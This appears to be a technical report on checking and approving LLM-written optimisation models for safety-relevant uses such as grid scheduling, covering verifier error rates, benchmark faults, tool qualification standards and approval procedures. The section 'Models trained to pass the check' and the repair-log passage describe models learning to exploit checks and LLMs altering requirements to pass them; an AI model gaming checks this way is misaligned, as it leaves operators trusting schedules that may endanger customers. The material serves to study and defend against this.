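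Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied systems that write k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Across 185 sets of scored answers, median accuracy came within about three percentage points of its best value by k = 10. They warn against choosing k from the same curve used to report its accuracy, because the chosen k may look best partly by chance. A team can reduce this risk by fixing k beforehand or testing the chosen k on new cases.

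A small test with known answers is often enough to choose the limit. Iyengar's method used about 32 drafts per task on half the tasks to choose settings for the other half, and those settings came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Most of this research reuses outputs from older models, so the percentages are dated, but the formula applies to any model.

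### Models trained to pass the check

Some LLMs learn to write formulations through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from a check, training also makes wrong formulations that pass the check more likely.

Suppose training raises the share of correct drafts from 50% to 60% but also raises b, the share of wrong drafts that the check accepts, from 0.3 to 0.9. If the check accepts every correct draft (a = 1), it now accepts 96% of all drafts instead of 65%. The share of accepted drafts that are right falls from 76.9% to 62.5%, so a pass is weaker evidence even though the model has improved.

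SIRL is a model of this kind. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded it for using the right output format, for writing code that runs and for reaching a known optimal value. In a second stage, correct answers earned a bonus for using advanced techniques such as big-M constraints, which in the third section let an idle unit produce 10 MW. No part of the reward compared the constraints with the problem text.

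The known values came from LLMs too. An LLM answered each training problem in ten roles, and a program chose the answer that agreed most with the others on the optimal value, the direction of the objective and the numbers of binary and integer variables. If most of the answers omit the same constraint, the training rewards leaving it out.

SIRL's 7-billion-parameter version returned a valid result for 96.0% of the IndustryOR problems, but only 33.0% of its answers were right. So for this model, code that runs is very weak evidence that the answer is right. Matching the known value is better evidence, but in the expert review for OptArgus, about a fifth of SIRL's matches came from unfaithful formulations. Training on solver rewards may not be the cause, because ORLM, which learned from worked examples instead, did worse.

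*StepORLM* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a second model that reads the whole solution and judges each step. The paper shows why this is needed with a five-city example in which the cheapest tour costs 158. A correct formulation needs constraints that forbid separate loops, because otherwise the solver may return one loop through three cities and another through two. Qwen3 left these constraints out and still got 158, since the cheapest pair of loops costs 161. If the road between cities E and G cost 68 instead of 72, the same formulation would return two loops costing 157 instead of a tour.

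When two drafts both reach the right value, StepORLM's training ranks the one with more correct steps higher, so it would rank the complete formulation above the incomplete one. But the step judge is trained only on cases where its verdict agreed with the solver's result. If the judge rejects Qwen3's tour for the missing constraints, its verdict conflicts with the solver's result, and the training discards the example that would help it catch this error.

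The judge can also choose among up to four drafts after training. This raised average accuracy over the benchmarks from 81.4% to 85.6% for StepORLM, and from 65.0% to 75.0% for ORLM, which had not trained with the judge. It therefore cut errors by 23% for StepORLM and 29% for ORLM. The smaller cut for StepORLM is consistent with a check being less informative about the model trained with it, but the difference is small and the models differ in other ways. The scores are based only on optimal values, so they don't show how many formulations were faithful.

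Research outside optimisation gives stronger evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the kind of error a check makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the check wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and only 0.6% of answers were right, compared with 85.6% when the check worked properly. A model can learn to trigger a consistent error but can't exploit random ones. In optimisation, one consistent error is accepting a formulation that omits a constraint which rarely affects the optimal value.

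LLM graders show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the points a model newly gained during training. The share that the grader awarded wrongly rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that pass. Detecting them takes separate audits of correctness. The same caution applies to a team that adjusts its prompts until more drafts pass, because it is also selecting for whatever the check accepts.

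### Measuring the false-acceptance rate

The most direct way to estimate b is to plant known errors in correct formulations and count how many pass. For the two-unit example, a tester could remove the reserve, swap the prices, reverse an inequality or count a unit that is off. Each faulty draft needs data for which the fault affects the result, such as a demand of 90 MW for the missing reserve.

Testing a check with planted errors measures b, the share of wrong drafts it accepts, for those errors only. Suppose a check catches every missing constraint but no misread sentences. If half the planted errors are of each kind, the measured b is 50%. If nine out of ten real mistakes are misread sentences, the true b is 90%. The tester should therefore plant errors in the proportions found in real drafts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers with generated wrong answers,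 similarly notes that its false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

Experts can also review real accepted outputs to measure their error rate directly, which is the figure the operator most needs. To find b, they must also review some rejected drafts. Suppose the check accepts 650 of 1,000 drafts and rejects 350. From a random sample of each group, the experts estimate that about 23% of the accepted drafts and all the rejected ones are wrong. About 150 wrong drafts therefore passed and 350 did not, so b is about 150/500, or 30%.

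If experts review 300 accepted outputs and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. With an error rate e, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when e is 0.99%, so at any higher rate the sample would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. One error among the 300 raises the 95% confidence limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

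This result depends on several conditions:

- **The cases are similar to future ones.** A review of 300 ordinary days gives no evidence about a day when a major line is out of service.
- **The cases are independent.** If one formulation produces 300 hourly schedules, a modelling mistake can affect all of them, so they count as a single test of the formulation.
- **The experts find the errors.** If they notice only 80% of wrong outputs, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%.
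- **The cases are fresh.** The LLM may have seen public problems in training, and a team that fixes an error and then repeats the same 300 cases has tested only that it fixed those cases.

Even a 1% error rate would allow about 88 wrong schedules a year if a system wrote a new formulation every hour.

The team should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the LLM, the prompt or the check. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so b, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 32% to 83% with no change to the verifier.

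### Errors in the benchmarks

Public benchmarks offer an easy way to estimate p, but many of their problems or answers are faulty. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) counted errors in several benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues list more of the survey's results. Zhang and colleagues had operations-research faculty and doctoral students review three test sets four times over a month.

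| Benchmark | Error rate in the survey | Problems that needed correction or clarification in *OptiMind* |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | at least 26.4% | – |
| MAMO-EasyLP | at least 8.1% | – |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| IndustryOR | at least 54.0% | 50% |
| OptMATH | – | 41% |

The faults include missing data, wrong answers, problems with no solution and unclear rules on whether a quantity must be a whole number. The last column is higher for MAMO-ComplexLP partly because the survey gives only a minimum and *OptiMind* also counts unclear wording.

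After the corrections, the accuracy of the same 20-billion-parameter model with the same prompts rose from 40–60% to 70–90%, so many of its apparent mistakes had been errors in the benchmark. If every fault in IndustryOR changed the answer, even a perfect modeller would score only about 46% on the original version. The 44% that Udell lists for OpenAI's o1 may therefore reflect the benchmark's faults as much as the model's ability.

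Faulty problems also affect training. Zhang and colleagues obtained a different final answer for 602 of the 2,700 problems in one training set. They chose the new answers by a vote among 64 LLM solutions, with hints about common mistakes, so errors that the LLM makes consistently may remain.

Discarding doubtful problems makes the benchmarks more accurate but much smaller. Zhou and colleagues kept 42 of IndustryOR's 100 problems and 18 from ComplexOR, so each remaining ComplexOR problem accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the score.

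### One matching value does not make two models equivalent

Even with a correct answer key, a matching optimal value is limited evidence that a draft is faithful. At a demand of 60 MW, the two-unit draft without a reserve constraint matches the correct model's cost and schedule, but it also allows unit B to meet the whole demand alone, which leaves no spare capacity. The solver never returns that schedule because it costs $2,400, more than the optimum.

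Conversely, two models can have different optimal values but lead to the same decision. If one draft states costs in dollars and another in cents, the optimal values are 2,200 and 220,000, but the schedule is the same. *SOVER* (2026) therefore compares the sets of best solutions and calls two formulations equivalent if a mapping takes the best solutions of one onto those of the other.

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) tests several relations between two models separately, including whether they allow the same solutions, rank them in the same order, and have the same optimal value and best solutions. For each relation it can settle, it produces evidence that a separate program can check. For example, it shows that a draft allows too much by giving a solution that satisfies the draft but breaks the reference model, such as B alone at 60 MW. It shows that two linear models allow the same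 solutions by deriving every constraint in each model from a weighted sum of the other's constraints, as in the Farkas certificates.

They applied this to drafts from three LLMs for 173 problems, each described in two ways:

| LLM | Drafts the program could read | Drafts that ran but failed at least one relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 334 of 346 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 of 346 | 35 |
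| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 196 of 346 | 25 |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because the program reports "unknown" when it can't prove a relation either way. Comparing the models' structure instead was too strict, because it rejected 25, 8 and 18 drafts, respectively, that the program proved to allow exactly the same solutions as the reference.

Requiring identical sets of solutions can also be too strict. Bai and colleagues give the example of a shipment that must cross two links, each with its own opening cost. One formulation has an on/off variable for each link, and the other has a single on/off variable for both. The two-variable version also allows solutions that pay to open one link and ship nothing. The one-variable version is an acceptable rewrite because it excludes these wasteful solutions without changing the best decision.

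All these methods need a correct reference model. A team that has one for a few test problems can at least compare it with the draft on several datasets.

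## Approving an output for use in a safety-relevant system

Whether an operator may use an accepted output depends on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would notice it in time, as well as on how often accepted outputs are right. Aviation and industrial-safety engineers have long faced the same question, because they rely on compilers, code generators and test programs that can also be wrong.

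### Tool qualification in aviation

Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, refers them to section 12.2 of the standard for rules on tools. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, summarises the main rule: a team has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives and doesn't verify the tool's output. Qualification means gathering evidence that the tool works as specified. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification, which is to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

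The evidence required to qualify a tool depends on what a faulty tool could do and how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. Such a failure could be catastrophic for level A software but would have minor effects for level D. TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level.

| Effect of a faulty tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
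| It could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, lists what a team has to show at each level. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 adapts the aircraft software standard to tools, and that other industries can set their own criteria and then use the same levels.

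An LLM that writes control code belongs in the first row. At level A, the LLM's developer would have to document its requirements and design about as strictly as those of the aircraft software, which nobody knows how to do for a network of learned weights. A program that checks the finished code belongs in the third row, or in the second if the team uses its result to skip other work, such as a code review. Checking the output is therefore much more practical than qualifying the LLM.

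### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly, for example by stopping a motor when someone opens the guard. Its part on software also covers tools used to develop and configure safety-related systems, according to EVS's catalogue entry, *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010). The standard sorts tools that run during development into three classes.

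| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Typical tool |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | no direct or indirect effect on the running program | text editor |
| T2 | could miss a fault but can't create one | static analyser |
| T3 | could put a fault into the running program | compiler |

According to AbsInt, a maker of code-analysis tools, T2 and T3 tools need a specification that covers their behaviour and any limits on their use. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that the tool meets its specification. This evidence can come from validating the tool or from experience of using it, which a presentation by the testing company UL (2024) describes as an extensive history of successful use.

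An LLM that writes a motor program is a T3 tool, and neither route, validation or a history of successful use, suits it well. Validation needs a specification that defines the right output for each input, which no LLM has. A history of successful use applies to only one version, and the provider may replace that version within months.

If a team argues that the LLM is no more than a text editor because an engineer reads everything it writes, the argument is only as strong as the engineer's review. An engineer reading a finished program may overlook a mistake in a line that looks right, because they haven't had to think about each line as they would when typing it.

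### Checking the output instead of the tool

If a separate check covers everything that matters about an output, how the output was produced makes little difference. For example, an engineer who has checked the six-line proof in the third section needs no evidence about the solver or the LLM that called it.

The check also has to cover what the LLM could have changed by mistake. Suppose the motor program satisfies all five of its properties but contains an extra line that switches off a cooling fan. A model checker given only the motor properties would accept it. A separate script can catch this by listing every output the code writes to and rejecting the code if any of them isn't part of the task. Restricted formats also help, because a JSON file that can only declare variables and constraints cannot switch off a fan.

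Approval then depends on showing that the checker works correctly and that the requirements it tests are correct and complete. Tool qualification helps with the checker but not with the requirements. If the 30 MW reserve is missing from the requirements, even a fully qualified checker will accept the $1,800 schedule.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design a safety function. The LLM-written motor program falls into the third group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements.

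A series called TS 22440 is meant to add them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three situations, including AI that helps to develop and verify safety functions. The standards committee is also preparing Part 3, which contains worked examples. The latest step recorded in that part's catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. Until the series is final, a project can use its drafts for ideas but can't claim to comply with it.

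### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. These systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the dates when the duties start. A component now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for performance optimisation or similar purposes doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists.

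Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended Act sets a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities will use.

It is unclear whether a scheduling tool for the two units would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, limit the high-risk group to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, and only when an officially designated critical operator uses it. They exclude tools that optimise cost or efficiency. One excluded example is a forecast of grid imbalances, even though a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. The scheduling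 tool would probably not be high-risk under these guidelines. But the July amendment includes in the group optimisation tools whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a schedule without enough reserve could contribute to a blackout.

The draft's electricity examples are also hard to reconcile. An AI system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or grid stability is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. Elsewhere, the European Commission writes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. It also treats several AI systems that together influence a decision as one system, so a team couldn't avoid the duties by describing the LLM as just a drafting module. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the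 end of 2026.

The motor program contains no AI once it is in the controller, even if an LLM wrote every line. The Act's duties for AI safety components therefore don't seem to apply to it, but machine-safety law and IEC 61508 still matter.

### Guidance from governments and grid bodies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, but it states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. The agencies place LLMs mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the control network. They recommend a person in the loop for active control, thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and logs that distinguish the AI's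 actions from those of people and other machines.

A verification loop can fit this guidance if the LLM only writes the draft, fixed programs check it and a person approves its use, but not if an LLM judge makes the final decision on a safety requirement.

In the US, Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. Plant owners who use AI must still meet the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's cybersecurity standards require them to control changes to any system with access to critical grid computers, which is difficult if an AI provider updates its model often.

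The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but a white paper isn't a binding standard. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, which the research institute EPRI launched in August (EPRI, 2026). The project will define levels of autonomy, tiers of use and evidence templates so that utilities can assess whether an AI system is ready for use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for control-room staff.

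### A procedure for approval

None of these documents gives a procedure for approving an LLM-written formulation or schedule. A workable one has six steps:

1. State exactly what the approval claims.
2. List the check behind each part of the claim.
3. List what no check covers.
4. Give each of those items to a named person.
5. Prepare a safe fallback before the loop starts.
6. Log every repair, and tie the approval to the versions that produced the result.

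In the previous power-grid example, the schedule that survived the loss of a line had A at 60 MW and B at 30 MW and 20 Mvar, and cost $2,400. The claim could be: "For this hour, the schedule meets 90 MW of demand, keeps 30 MW in reserve, and keeps voltages and line loads within limits whether both lines are in service or either one is lost."

The claim shouldn't include "at the lowest cost", because the solver proved that $2,200 was the minimum only for a formulation without lines. With the lines included, A at 63 MW and B at 27 MW would also pass and would cost $2,340.

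| Part of the claim | Check | What the check takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, unit limits and reserve | a separate program recalculates them | the demand forecast and unit data |
| Voltages and line loads, both lines in service | AC power flow | the records of the lines and of reactive demand |
| The same with one line lost | a second AC power flow | the same records, including the 70 MVA limit |

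The last column already contains some of the items that no check covers. Others come from comparing the claim with what could go wrong:

| Item that no check covers | Who settles it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| If unit A fails, B can supply only 60 of the 90 MW | system operator | confirmed help of 30 MW from neighbouring grids |
| A short circuit near A could make the grid unstable | stability engineer | a simulation, or a study that covers this schedule |
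| The real line limit may be below 70 MVA | line maintenance staff | the current rating of the equipment |
| The description may leave out a rule | control-room operator | a plain list of the rules in the model |

The first item is easy to miss because the schedule has 70 MW of spare capacity, well above the required 30 MW. But 40 MW of that is on unit A and is lost if A fails. The operator has to decide whether the reserve rule was meant to cover that case. If nobody can settle an item, the approver should either reject the schedule or state in writing that the claim excludes the item, so that the control room knows about the gap.

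A system that schedules every hour produces 8,760 schedules a year, too many for this kind of review. The team can instead approve the formulation once, after testing it at different levels of demand, and let programs check each hour's data and schedule. Any later edit to the formulation cancels the approval. People still have to confirm facts that change from day to day, such as which lines are out of service.

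### How well people find errors

There seems to be no published measurement of how well engineers find errors in LLM-written optimisation models. Indirect evidence comes from the PLC engineers who reviewed safety properties for Tu and colleagues. They caught at most 81% of the faulty tasks (43 of 53) in their first review, although they were specialists reading short logical statements.

Looking at what a rule does can also be a more effective check than reading it. For example, the mistaken "at most 2GB" rule in Bhat and colleagues' tests was found in a review of the agent's runs. For the two-unit model, a reviewer should see the list of rules and a few schedules, each marked as accepted or rejected by the model. One of the schedules should have unit A running alone at 90 MW.

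CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can make staff less attentive and erode the skills they need when the AI fails. They also warn that false alarms distract operators. They don't give error rates for either problem.

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known faults in some of the drafts they receive and removing those drafts before use. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The test should include faults that are hard to see, such as a missing constraint, because reviewers will probably catch a wrong number more often.

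Reviewers may also do better if they write down the requirements before they see the draft, as OPT-Kraken's LLM does.

### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an output is safe only if the system can stop or keep running safely without it. A motor can usually stay off until an engineer corrects its program, though one that drives a cooling pump may have to keep running. Shutting off a power grid is unsafe for its customers, so the operator needs another schedule.

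Yesterday's schedule may not work as a fallback. If demand was 60 MW and A met it alone, repeating that schedule today would leave customers 30 MW short. The fallback therefore has to pass the same checks with today's data. In the example, it could be A at 50 MW and B at 40 MW, which costs $2,600 but puts less load on the lines than the proposed schedule. A conventional program or an engineer should prepare the fallback, so that it is still available if the LLM fails.

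The loop also needs a deadline. If the units need 30 minutes' notice, the loop has to stop at least 30 minutes before they must act, even if the next repair might succeed. If the fallback also fails its checks, the decision goes to the control room under its emergency procedures.

### A log of every repair

The log should let another engineer reconstruct how the accepted version came about. For the missing reserve in the first section, an entry could look like this:

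```
draft 1        no reserve constraint: A 90 MW, B off, $1,800
rejected by    schedule check: 10 MW spare, 30 MW required
edit           reserve constraint added by the LLM
source         "keep 30 MW of spare capacity"
checks rerun   all
result         draft 2: A 70 MW, B 20 MW, $2,200
versions       LLM, prompt, solver, solver settings, data file
approved by    name and time
```

The draft numbers show how many attempts the answer took, and the source line shows whether the LLM restored a requirement or changed one to get past a check. If the same repair appears every week, the team should add the missing rule to the template.

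A team can tell from the versions when an approval has expired. Under IEC 61508, a team has to qualify each new version of a development tool. Similarly, it should repeat the tests whenever the LLM, solver or prompt changes, even if the formulation looks the same.

### When advice needs less evidence

A system that only advises an operator can often go into use with less evidence than one that acts by itself, because the operator may catch its mistakes. For example, suppose the team will tolerate one wrong action per 1,000 outputs. If operators stop a share h of the wrong outputs, the system's outputs can be wrong at a rate of up to 0.001 / (1 − h). The last column uses the previous section's rule for a review that finds no errors.

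| Wrong outputs the operator stops | Tolerable error rate | Cases without an error needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| None, the system acts automatically | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 80% | 0.5% | about 600 |

The lower rows apply only if the operator has enough time, information from another source and the ability to ignore the advice safely. An engineer reviewing a maintenance request for the next day may meet all of these conditions. An operator with ten seconds to approve disconnecting a district does not, so the system needs nearly the same evidence as an automatic one. The same is true if operators look only at the requests the tool flags, because they cannot catch the ones it misses.

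CISA and its partners make a similar distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations staff can put through their existing process for approving changes, and systems that control equipment directly, where problems can escalate before anyone notices. They recommend testing on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems outside live operation.

A period of advisory use can provide evidence for letting the system act automatically later, but operators should record their own decisions before they see its advice. Otherwise, a high rate of agreement may only show that they have learned to follow the advice.
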